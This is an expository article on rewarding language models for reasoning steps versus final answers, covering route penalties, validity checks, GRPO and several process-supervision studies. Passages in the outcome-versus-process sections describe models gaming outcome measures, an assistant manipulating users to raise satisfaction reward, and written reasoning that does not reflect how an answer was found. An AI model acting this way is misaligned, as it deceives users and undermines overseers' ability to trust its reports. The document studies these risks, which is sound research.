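# When Penalizing Departure from Expert Reasoning Routes Is Desirable

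## What counts as a departure, and what a penalty buys and costs

In language model training, a route penalty is any reduction in a model's reward because its written reasoning differs from the route an expert took, whether or not the reasoning is valid. Developers can reward correct answers alone, or they can also judge the steps, in which case they need something to compare them with. An expert's worked solution is the obvious candidate because it is normally sound and a reader can follow it, but many problems have other solutions too.

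### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. The model is the policy, the rule that picks each action. Unlike a game of Go, which ends with a winner, a paragraph has no built-in score, so developers have to construct a reward.

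In each round of training, the model writes several attempts at a problem, the reward function scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, uses only relative scores. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group receives the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

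A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used such a reward to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They required a fixed layout but did not otherwise constrain the reasoning, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

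A process reward depends on the reasoning steps. Often a critic, which is a second model or the same model in a second role, grades the policy's output. The critic may compare the steps with a reference route, the sequence of steps in an expert's worked solution. This comparison produces a route penalty. Or the critic may run a validity check, which judges whether each step follows and does not require the expert's method. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) takes the second approach in its instructions for writing scoring criteria. Under these instructions, when a problem has several feasible solutions, the criteria should not force one method and should check whether the chosen one is correct, complete and self-consistent.

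Training can also use expert traces (worked solutions written by a human or a stronger model) without a reward. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce them word by word, which discourages every departure, even the use of a synonym.

Inverse reinforcement learning offers another use for the same traces. It searches for a reward under which an expert's behaviour would be optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that maximizes it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of driving, where people can show what they want more easily than they can write down how to trade one aim against another. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes all behaviour optimal, so *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterizing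 the whole set of rewards that fit. Researchers such as Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the method to reasoning by inferring a reward from worked solutions and using it to score new attempts. The same ambiguity arises there. If an expert sums every series with the same formula, the traces fit a reward for using that formula just as well as a reward for sound derivation.

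### Four kinds of departure

A solution can depart from the reference route by using different wording or a different method, by including a step that does not follow, or by leaving steps out. A measure of distance from the expert's text registers all four, though they call for quite different treatment.

A solution that differs from the expert's only in wording makes the same argument, and hardly anyone wants to penalize that for its own sake. A solution that uses a different method reaches the answer through sound steps that the expert didn't take. A step that doesn't follow is an error even if the final answer is correct, and a correct answer reached by reasoning that doesn't justify it is an unsound correct answer (many papers call it a false positive). When a solution omits steps, every statement in it may be true, but the reader still can't see why.

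Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of how researchers grade written reasoning, class errors as failures of validity and omissions as failures of coherence. Their example of incoherence is a step that adds 42 to 16 when nothing earlier explains where the 42 came from. The addition is correct, and the step may even be deducible from the problem, but a link is missing. They consider coherence the more subjective criterion. One group of annotators judged it necessary to state that a part of something is present in that thing, while another group did not. Agreement with a known solution falls under a separate criterion, utility, which covers whether a step helps to reach the right answer, so on this view following the reference and being right need to be measured separately.

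Scores in use often merge them. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, human graders work from a skeleton of N standard steps, count the number M that a solution covers, and award 7 × M/N points for process. Read literally, the rubric gives a sound step from another method no credit, the same as a missing step. *StructReward* (2026) builds overlap with reference steps into a training reward, but counts that overlap only when the final answer is correct. Under the published weights, if each component runs from 0 to 1, a correct and properly formatted answer with no overlap earns 0.35, while one that fully matches the reference can earn about 1.21. A valid solution by an unlisted method would therefore earn less than a third of the available reward.

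Providing more than one reference solution reduces the problem. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) reports that a coherent solution can score low against one annotated reference and high against another, and notes that a single reference "may unfairly penalize" valid trajectories. It supplies several solutions wherever alternative strategies exist, so a model needs to be close to only one of them. However, a method that no annotator thought of can still be penalized.

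### Arguments for and against the expert's route

The argument for a route penalty is that an expert's solution tends to be both rigorous and legible, meaning that a reader can easily follow and check it. If a model reasons along such a route, its reasoning may also be monitorable, meaning that an overseer can predict or detect the model's conduct from what it writes. Comparing the model's reasoning with a good example lets developers reward these properties together without having to define each one. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, make a related case for feedback on steps in general. Such feedback selects for steps that people understand, whereas optimizing for outcomes may produce strategies that nobody can follow, if those are the easiest way to a good score. DeepSeek-R1-Zero supports part of this concern.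 Guo and colleagues report that its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. This is a failure of legibility but is little evidence about rigor, since the model's answers were very often right.

Another argument for the penalty is practical. When problems are so hard that a small model almost never solves them, an outcome reward gives every attempt zero, and GRPO can't learn from them. A reward for similarity to an expert's text still ranks the attempts. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 difficult questions and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Rewarding the similarity of the whole solution gave an average score of 25.9, against 24.5 for an outcome reward and 24.6 for the model before this training. Rewarding similarity step by step gave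 a higher score still. The whole-solution gain is small, though, and some of the tests have only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by over three points.

The argument is weakest on monitorability, which depends on faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which may happen in the network's activations. A reward for resembling an expert improves the text but might not make it a more accurate description of the computation. A model could conceivably write the expert's steps because they are rewarded and find its answer in some other way.

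The penalty's main drawback is the loss of valid methods that the expert did not use. Guo and colleagues argue that training a model to replicate human thought caps its performance at the level of the human examples and prevents it from exploring better routes that are not human-like. Their results support this claim less firmly than they state it. An intermediate model that they started on thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning scored 59.0% on AIME, well below the 77.9% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and they attribute the shortfall to the small size of that starting set. After further reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, the finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8%, so the human examples used early in training did not cap its final performance. This comparison does not test a penalty applied throughout training, which is a stronger constraint.

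An outcome reward can also disfavor new methods. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of GRPO in formal theorem proving, found that the algorithm mostly reinforces solutions that the model was already likely to write and does little to reinforce rare correct ones. Some unusual derivations would therefore disappear even without a route penalty, and their loss should not be attributed to the penalty. The study does not establish whether the same bias holds for models that write long chains of thought.

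### The first ten odd numbers

A small problem, finding the sum of the first ten odd numbers (1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19), shows how the rewards differ.

The reference route adds the first ten odd numbers with the formula for an evenly spaced series, which multiplies the number of terms by the average of the first and last, giving 10 × (1 + 19)/2 = 100. Another route is geometric and starts from one corner cell of a 10 by 10 square. The cells bordering it form an L of 3, the next L has 5, and so on up to an L of 19 that completes the square, so the odd numbers add up to its 100 cells. This fully justifies the answer without a series formula. A third solver notices that 1 + 3 is 2 × 2 and that 1 + 3 + 5 is 3 × 3, and concludes that ten terms must give 10 × 10. The answer is right and the pattern does hold, but two cases do not establish it. Extending a pattern this way can give a wrong answer. For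 example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six, not 32.

The text-similarity reward uses Deng and colleagues' formula, 2M/T, where T is the combined length of the two texts and M is the number of elements in the blocks they share in the same order. Deng and colleagues apply it to individual steps of a solution and don't score the model's inner monologue. Here it compares whole solutions word by word, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The table includes a fourth solution, which uses the expert's method but words it differently.

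| Solution | Outcome reward | Text similarity | Validity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: "There are ten terms, from 1 to 19. Their sum is ten times the average of 1 and 19, or 100." | 1 | 1.00 | passes |
| Same method, other words: "The mean term is 10, and ten of them make 100." | 1 | 0.19 | passes |
| Square: "Cut a 10 by 10 square into L-shaped strips of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 cells. The square has 100 cells." | 1 | 0.22 | passes |
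| Two cases: "There are ten terms, from 1 to 19. The first two sum to 4 and the first three to 9, so their sum is ten times ten, or 100." | 1 | 0.60 | fails |

The outcome reward cannot distinguish any of these solutions. The similarity reward scores the unsound solution well above both valid alternatives because that solution opens and closes with the expert's phrases. Different phrasing would change the scores, and an unsound solution in fresh words could easily score below the square. The similarity reward is a flawed measure of reasoning because its ranking depends on vocabulary.

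A critic that recognized methods rather than words would fix some of this. It would give full credit to the reworded solution and reject the two-case argument. But it would also reject the square, and better matching wouldn't change that, because the square does depart from the reference. Only the validity check accepts the first three solutions and rejects the last, but it has trouble with omissions. If the model writes only "100", the similarity score falls to 0.09, but the validity check finds no false step. To reject the bare answer, it must require completeness as well as correctness. Somebody then has to decide how much explanation is enough, which is the judgement on which Lee and Hockenmaier's annotators disagreed.

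### How often luck pays

Whether unsound correct answers deserve this much attention depends on how common they are. Let p be the probability that an attempt reasons soundly, and suppose for simplicity that sound reasoning always gives the right answer. Let g be the probability that any other attempt is right anyway. An outcome reward then pays for a fraction p of sound attempts and a fraction (1 − p)g of unsound ones, so the unsound share of rewarded answers is

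(1 − p)g / (p + (1 − p)g).

If the model reasons soundly on a problem one time in five, p is 0.2. When the problem is multiple choice with four options and the other attempts are effectively blind guesses, g is 0.25 and the unsound share is 0.2/0.4, or 50%. When the answer is a whole number below 1,000, g is about 0.001 and the share is about 0.4%. The share also falls as the model improves. With p = 0.8 and four options, it is about 6%. So lucky answers are mainly a problem on hard questions with few possible answers.

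The low figure for free-form answers applies only to blind guessing. A solver who extrapolates from two cases is not guessing blindly, and this shortcut succeeds every time on the odd-numbers problem. So g measures how well the available shortcuts work, and the answer format alone does not determine that. Measured shares vary accordingly, from 6.6% of correct answers with low process scores in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* to the 51.8% that Lee and Hockenmaier cite for olympiad-level problems.

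An outcome reward does encourage sound reasoning somewhat. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use the same quantities but let sound reasoning fail sometimes, so that it gives the right answer with probability α, while unsound reasoning does so with probability β. They prove that if α exceeds β and the groups of attempts are large enough, GRPO with an outcome reward gives sound attempts a positive adjustment on average and unsound ones a negative adjustment. In the four-option example, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each sound attempt receives about +1.22 and the unsound attempts average −0.31.

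An unsound attempt that happens to be right receives +1.22, exactly what a sound one gets, so training discourages unsound reasoning, on average, only through the attempts that get the answer wrong. A shortcut that is rarely wrong is therefore barely discouraged. If it is right more often than the model's careful reasoning, perhaps because long derivations leave more room for mistakes, training favours the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which they connect with biases that a model picks up in its earlier training. They also found, late in one of their own training runs, that a substantial fraction of the correct answers to easier questions still rested on flawed reasoning. They used another language model to judge soundness, checking each solution several times because its verdicts sometimes conflicted, so the exact size of that fraction is uncertain. *Learning to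 Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that an outcome reward raised accuracy on a logic benchmark from 46.0% to 91.31% while invalid steps remained frequent.

### Weighing the two losses

A route penalty removes both unsound successes and valid new methods, so whether to use it depends on how many there are of each and how much harm each error does. Suppose, with invented proportions, that out of 100 correct answers, 60 follow the expert's route, 30 are unsound and 10 use valid methods that the expert did not write. Let U be the harm from rewarding one unsound success, and N the harm from losing one new method. A penalty that eliminates both groups prevents 30U of harm and causes 10N, so it is worthwhile if N is less than 3U.

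Now suppose a validity check already removes 80% of the unsound answers and wrongly rejects 10% of the new methods. That leaves 6 of the 30 unsound answers and 9 of the 10 new methods. Adding the route penalty would then avoid only 6U of harm but still lose 9N of value, so it is worthwhile only if N, the value of a new method, is less than two thirds of U, the harm of an unsound answer.

This result depends on the quality of the check. A check that caught only 20% of the unsound answers, with the same rate of wrong rejections, would leave 24 unsound answers against 9 new methods, and the threshold would rise back to about 2.7. A route penalty is therefore most useful where nobody can check steps reliably without the expert's solution. The threshold also changes if some new methods would disappear even without the penalty, as the findings on GRPO suggest. If 5 of the 10 would disappear under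 a plain outcome reward, the penalty without a validity check causes the loss of only the other 5, and it is worth using up to N = 6U.

U and N vary greatly with how the model is used. Uesato and colleagues observe that where users can quickly confirm an answer, errors in the final answer are a fairly complete measure of performance, so U is small. In education, U is larger because the steps are part of what the student needs. N is small for a tutor whose pupils never see the square, but may be very large for a mathematician who uses the model hoping for a new proof.

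All of these thresholds assume that the penalty removes the unsound answers, which a penalty based on word overlap may not do. With a cut-off anywhere between 0.22 and 0.60, the similarity reward in the odd-numbers example would discard both the square and a reworded version of the expert's own method, but keep the argument from two cases. If that pattern were typical, the penalty would discard new methods without removing unsound ones, and it would not be worthwhile at any positive value of N.

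## School and competition mathematics: the first comparisons of step feedback with answer feedback

Two experiments in mathematics, published in 2022 and 2023, gave early measurements of how often right answers rest on faulty reasoning and how well a critic can find the faults without the expert's solution. They also framed the debate over feedback on answers, called outcome supervision, and feedback on steps, called process supervision.

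### School word problems

Uesato and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained one version on answers alone. After seeing five worked examples, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions that ended in the right number, then repeated the cycle. They trained another version by supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's human-written solutions. This takes far more human work, because a written solution is hundreds of tokens long, while an answer alone is one to four tokens.

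They also trained two critics. The answer-trained critic learned to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The step-trained critic learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct, using 9,856 human labels on 1,560 solutions. They could use either critic to choose among 96 solutions to a test problem or to supply the reward for further training. Without a critic, they used the model's most frequent answer.

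The researchers counted wrong final answers on 1,319 test problems. For most systems they also gave human raters 200 solutions with right answers and asked whether any step was faulty.

| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
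| Answers only | Answer-trained critic | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained critic | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Step-trained critic | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Reward from answer-trained critic, no fine-tuning on human solutions | Answer-trained critic | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then reward from answer-trained critic | Answer-trained critic | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
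| Human solutions, then reward from step-trained critic | Step-trained critic | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The lower end of each range includes only solutions in which both raters found a fault, and the upper end includes those in which at least one did.

The model that learned from answers alone got almost as many final answers right as the one that learned from human solutions. But its reasoning was worse, and 19.8% of its solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the other model. The ranges around these figures overlap heavily because raters often disagreed about solutions that reach the correct answer, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact gaps.

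One of the faulty solutions answers a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly finds 6 masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day", and multiplies 6 by 2 to get the right answer, 12. An expert would probably write the same calculations, so a critic that compared only the calculations with a reference route would pass this solution and miss the false statement, which a reader checking each sentence would catch.

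Supervised fine-tuning on the human solutions is the closest thing to a route penalty in this experiment, since it discourages any departure from their text. It was associated with sounder reasoning and no loss of final-answer accuracy, which is some evidence in favour of expert routes. However, a model that never trained on those solutions came down to 5.5% faulty reasoning once the answer-trained critic supplied its reward, so imitation was not the only way to get most of the benefit. Uesato and colleagues did not count how many valid alternative methods the imitating model lost, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit of imitation outweighed any such loss.

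### Why a critic trained on answers learned to check steps

Unexpectedly, the answer-trained critic's predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels on which it had trained (77%). Uesato and colleagues suggest that the critic could predict whether a solution would end correctly either by working out the answer internally and comparing, or by checking the steps for mistakes, which is simpler. Checking the steps works on GSM8K because a wrong step there seldom leads to the right number.

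This would explain why a reward from the critic produced sounder reasoning than a direct check of the answer. With the critic, 5.5% of right answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 12.4% with the direct check. Although the critic was trained only on answer labels, its reward worked much like step feedback.

Uesato and colleagues expected the effect to be weaker outside mathematics, where bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, for example, may earn high reward by manipulating users. A critic trained to predict satisfaction would then give manipulative steps high scores, whereas a person judging each step might reject them.

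### Competition problems and 800,000 step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used MATH, a harder dataset that includes competition problems. Its feedback dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had. Under the instructions, human labelers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable in context, easy to verify and made progress towards the solution, neutral if it met every condition except progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the dataset, labelers stopped at the first negative step.

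These labels record whether a step is right, not whether an expert would have taken it. Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers the correct final answer but withheld the reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. Uesato and colleagues had shown their annotators the reference solution, although they too asked only about mistakes. In an early trial where annotators also rewrote the mistaken step, some rewrites stayed too close to the reference even when the model was partway through a different, valid approach. Showing annotators an expert's solution can therefore unintentionally turn a check for mistakes into a penalty for taking a different route.

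In one published example, the problem is to find an odd number t below 23 such that t(t + 2) is 1 more than a multiple of 23. The solution that the step-trained critic ranked highest out of 1,860 rewrites the condition in terms of the square of t + 1, tries a few values until one works, and derives t = 17. Every step is correct. An expert might prefer a more systematic search, but the critic was not trained to favor one.

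The labels leave some room for the labeler's taste. A labeler could mark an unfamiliar move as unreasonable because its purpose was not yet clear, which would penalize an unusual route. Counting neutral steps as negative rather than positive made little difference, lowering the critic's success rate from 78.2% to 77.4%.

Lightman and colleagues tested how well a critic selects among solutions. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and never trained it on the critic's scores. For each of 500 held-out test problems, they drew many solutions, had a critic choose one, and checked that solution's final answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-trained critic picked a right answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both an answer-trained critic and a majority vote at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number increased. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved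 without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision. On more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step-trained critic scored 72.9% and the answer-trained critic 63.8%.

The two large critics had learned from different solutions, however, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained three kinds of critic on exactly the same solutions, with the large step-trained critic standing in for human labelers:

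- One kind learned from the large critic's label on each step, up to the first mistake.
- Another learned from a single verdict on the whole solution, "correct" only if the large critic had accepted every step.
- The last learned from an automatic check of the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and the single verdict did noticeably better than the answer check. The single verdict and the step labels reject the same solutions, so step labels do better because they show where the mistake is. The verdict does better than the answer check mostly because it gives no credit for correct answers reached by unsound reasoning. Lightman and colleagues caution that such answers are arguably overrepresented in MATH, and they consider the single verdict the fairer standard for outcome supervision. A plain answer check would fall less far behind where bad reasoning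 rarely reaches a right answer.

They also suggest why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. In their own data, a small amount of step feedback did about as well as a large amount of answer feedback, and the advantage of step feedback appeared as the number of labels grew.

Unlike in the 2022 experiment, they graded each chosen solution only by its final answer. The results therefore show that step labels help a critic find right answers, but they don't show how many of the chosen solutions were sound. The critic did miss some errors. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five differently coloured balls to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then returns a random ball. The chance that the bags end up the same is 1/3, because after Alice's move two of Bob's six balls have the colour she moved. The critic accepted a solution that counted only one of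 those two balls and got 1/6.

Both experiments provide mostly indirect evidence about route penalties. They show that judging steps on their merits can produce sounder reasoning and better answers, but neither tested a reward that rejects valid steps for departing from an expert's route.

### The argument for supervising process, and the reply

The general case for step feedback predates these results. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research organization Ought, contrasts systems optimized for results with systems built from parts that people understand. Ought gives two reasons to prefer the latter. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting over decades or judging a policy, have no outcome that anyone can observe in time to train on. Engineers faced a similar problem with the James Webb Space Telescope, which they expected to work because they understood the plan and the parts,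 not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. Second, outcome measures are imperfect, and corrupting the measure will be easier for a capable enough system than doing what its designers wanted.

Uesato and colleagues state that worry more precisely. If people judge each action when the system proposes it, later changes in their preferences do not alter the reward for that action, so the system gains nothing by influencing those preferences. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano and says it is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

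Both of Ought's reasons require someone who can judge a step before its result is known, but they don't require the step to be the one an expert would have chosen. Ought proposes collecting both demonstrations and feedback for each part of a task. Demonstrations would bring in the expert's own habits, but Ought's argument doesn't depend on demonstrations.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced Lightman and colleagues' results, makes the stronger claim that step rewards directly train a model to write reasoning that humans endorse. This could mean that people accept each step when they read it, or that the model reasons as people would. PRM800K supports only the first interpretation, and even that remains a prediction because the experiment never trained a solver on the rewards. Uesato and colleagues did train one, and 3.8% of its reasoning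 was faulty, compared with 3.5% when the same critic only selected among solutions. These figures are too small and noisy to show whether the extra training helped or hurt.

OpenAI also reports a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up for a safer method, but here the method OpenAI considers safer also performed better. Lightman and colleagues limit this finding to mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) likewise leaves open whether critics trained on step labels in mathematics can find errors in medicine, law or biology, where reasoning is less orderly and errors are harder to agree on.

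Defenders of outcome rewards reply that a learner judged only on results can surpass its teacher. Ought concedes in its essay that a system trained as a whole on a single measure will almost always score better on that measure, and that such systems displaced more structured ones in vision and language. It also cites MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can optimize a layout for power and area, but giving feedback on its steps would require detailed expert knowledge.

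This reply is a strong objection to route penalties but a weaker one to validity checks, because the validity of a proof step doesn't depend on who found it. Validity checks run into trouble when the judge cannot follow the step, or when a move is good only because of its effect on the result, as in a board game.

### Does answer feedback need more data?

Lightman and colleagues explain their result by credit assignment, the problem of working out which step made an answer wrong. On hard problems nearly every attempt contains an error somewhere, so the label "wrong" carries little information. If learning from answers needed far more data as a result, developers would have a practical reason to judge steps by whatever standard they had, including an expert's route.

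Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, examined this reason mathematically. In their model, a solution has H steps, each step earns a reward, and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. Process data list every reward, and outcome data list only the total. A learner with outcome data can still estimate the step rewards. It considers a set of K candidate reward functions, chooses the one whose totals best fit the observed totals, and uses its values as if they were step feedback. With n solutions in the data, the fitted function misjudges the expected reward of a policy by at most a constant times

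H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n),

except with probability δ. Here C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state. Besides the sum, the result assumes that the true reward function is among the K candidates and that C is finite. Learning from outcomes then costs more than learning from steps only by a factor that grows as a power of H. Keeping the bound constant when solutions double in length takes eight times as many of them.

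The result is surprising because a fitted function might overrate one step and underrate the next by the same amount, and the errors would cancel in the total. Shared states keep such errors from doing harm. Suppose two openings lead to the same midpoint, and either of two endings can follow. If two solutions have different openings but the same ending, their totals differ by exactly the difference between the openings. The totals don't show whether some fixed amount belongs to the openings or to the endings, but moving it between them doesn't change any comparison between policies.

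If the state is the whole text so far, written reasoning has no such shared midpoints, because two solutions that open differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a method of learning from preferences, where C becomes a ratio for entire solutions and can grow exponentially. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, the ratio for the whole solution is 2^20, or about a million. The bound still holds but is of little use. The usual guarantees for step feedback depend on the same coverage measure, so they weaken too. The theorem removes a general reason to think that answer feedback is inferior, but it does not show that the two kinds of feedback are equally good for language models.

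The theorem also leaves the choice of objective open, because it concerns how much data it takes to learn a given objective. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Assigning 0 to every step except the last satisfies the assumption about sums, and a learner could recover those rewards perfectly without finding out whether any step was sound. Someone who objects to rewarding correct answers reached by unsound reasoning is objecting to the objective, which the theorem takes as given.

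The same limit applies to another of their results, about a popular way of producing step feedback without human labels. A developer has a model complete a partial solution many times and counts how often it succeeds. If the success rate is 40% before a step and 70% after it, the step has an advantage of 0.3. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding advantages leads to the same best policy as rewarding outcomes, whichever model writes the completions, whereas rewarding the raw rate of 70% can lead to a worse policy. This method doesn't need an expert route, but a leap from two cases to a general pattern also raises the chance of a right answer whenever the pattern happens to hold, so it would have a positive advantage.

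### When grading answers teaches a model to grade steps

Answer-trained critics agree with step labels on GSM8K, but less so on harder problems. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) retrained two earlier kinds of answer-trained critic on 197,000 examples. They tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark that requires a critic to find the first faulty step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The better critic scored 63.6 out of 100 on GSM8K problems and 34.3 on olympiad problems.

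Fan and colleagues then had a critic write out its reasoning before labeling each step and giving a verdict on the outcome. They rewarded it only when the verdict was right. After training on 3,200 graded solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters improved its average score from 60.3 to 85.2, though nobody had told it which steps were wrong. The written reasoning seems essential, since in a comparison with a related model, training raised the score by 13.9 points with it and by only 0.7 when the critic gave labels alone.

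They offer two information bounds to explain this. Let D be the true outcome, Y the true step labels, Z the critic's written thought, and R the critic's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, that remains given R. I(Z; D | R) is the information that the thought adds about the outcome. If the critic's verdict is wrong with probability P, and H_b(P) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability, then

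I(Z; D | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P)

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ I(Z; D | R) − H(D | Y, R).

The upper bound implies that if a critic cannot tell the outcome at a glance but still gives accurate verdicts, its thought must contain information about the outcome. The lower bound implies that most of this information must also be about the steps, provided that the step labels nearly determine the outcome.

When the outcome label checks only the final answer, faulty solutions that reach the right answer undermine that proviso. Suppose that half of all solutions are sound and always right, that the critic can tell nothing at a glance, and that 5% of its verdicts are wrong. If faulty solutions never reach the right answer, the thought must carry at least 0.71 bits about the steps. That guaranteed minimum falls to 0.26 bits if faulty solutions are right a quarter of the time, as with blind guesses among four options,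 and to 0.02 bits if they are right half the time. The guarantee is therefore weakest where faulty solutions most often reach the right answer, which is also where step feedback matters most.

Even a large guaranteed amount of information about the steps does not mean that the critic has located the error. A thought containing only the word "wrong" carries such information, since it implies that at least one step is faulty. The evidence that these critics find the faulty step comes from ProcessBench, not the bounds. The bounds also describe a critic that grades solutions, and they do not imply that a solver rewarded for its answers will reason soundly.

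Fan and colleagues list four conditions that should weaken the transfer from verdicts to steps. The critic may predict the outcome from surface features, training may fail to make its verdicts accurate, the steps may not settle the outcome, or a weak model may be unable to put its checks into words. They found signs that the steps did not settle the outcome in tasks where a model uses tools over many turns. Average gains there were between 2.5 and 5.4 points, and one model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. Failures in such tasks often come from an action the model never took or evidence it never gathered, so no single step is clearly wrong.

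Fan and colleagues also observed a shortcut in a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its verdicts improved quickly during training, but its step judgements peaked early and then deteriorated. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. Where no step labels exist to reveal the problem, they suggest stopping training once verdict accuracy levels off and the critic's responses start to shorten.

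## Right answers from unsound derivations: rubric rewards for a small mathematics model

Lightman and colleagues used their critic only to choose among solutions. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one to train a solver. They replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole derivation, which the critic marks against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the problem. They intended the rubrics to accept any valid method, so their experiment tests whether a developer can discourage correct answers reached by unsound reasoning without requiring the model to follow a reference route.

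### Six kinds of unsound correct answer

Mang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on an outcome reward. They had it write four solutions to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024 and three other collections of mostly competition mathematics. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model from Google, drafted a list of the ways the smaller model had reached right answers through faulty reasoning. Four doctoral students then read the solutions, revised the list and sorted the unsound solutions into six types.

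| Type | What the model does | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | Infers a general rule from a few cases | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it even for every n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that does not affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | Ignores a condition that an operation requires | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
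| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a convenient special case | Takes a triangle to be equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that gives the right number | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the right result after steps that do not lead to it | Suddenly writes x = 1003 after some confused working | 21 |

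Some of these types are more serious than others. A solver who forgets to rule out x = 0 can fix the argument in one line, but an argument that depends on cancelling the 6s can't be fixed.

One of the model's solutions contains three of the types. The problem asks for every pair of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, that satisfies

f^(g(n)+1)(n) + g^(f(n))(n) + g(n+1) = f(n+1) + 1

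for every n, where f^k means applying f k times. The model tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, and finds that both pairs fail at n = 1. Next it writes down f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. This is the right answer, but nothing before it leads there, so it is a miracle step. The model checks the pair only at n = 1 and concludes that it works for all n, which is an overgeneralization. Finally, while arguing that no other pair works, it reads f²(n) as n squared instead of f(f(n)), an error that leaves the answer unchanged.

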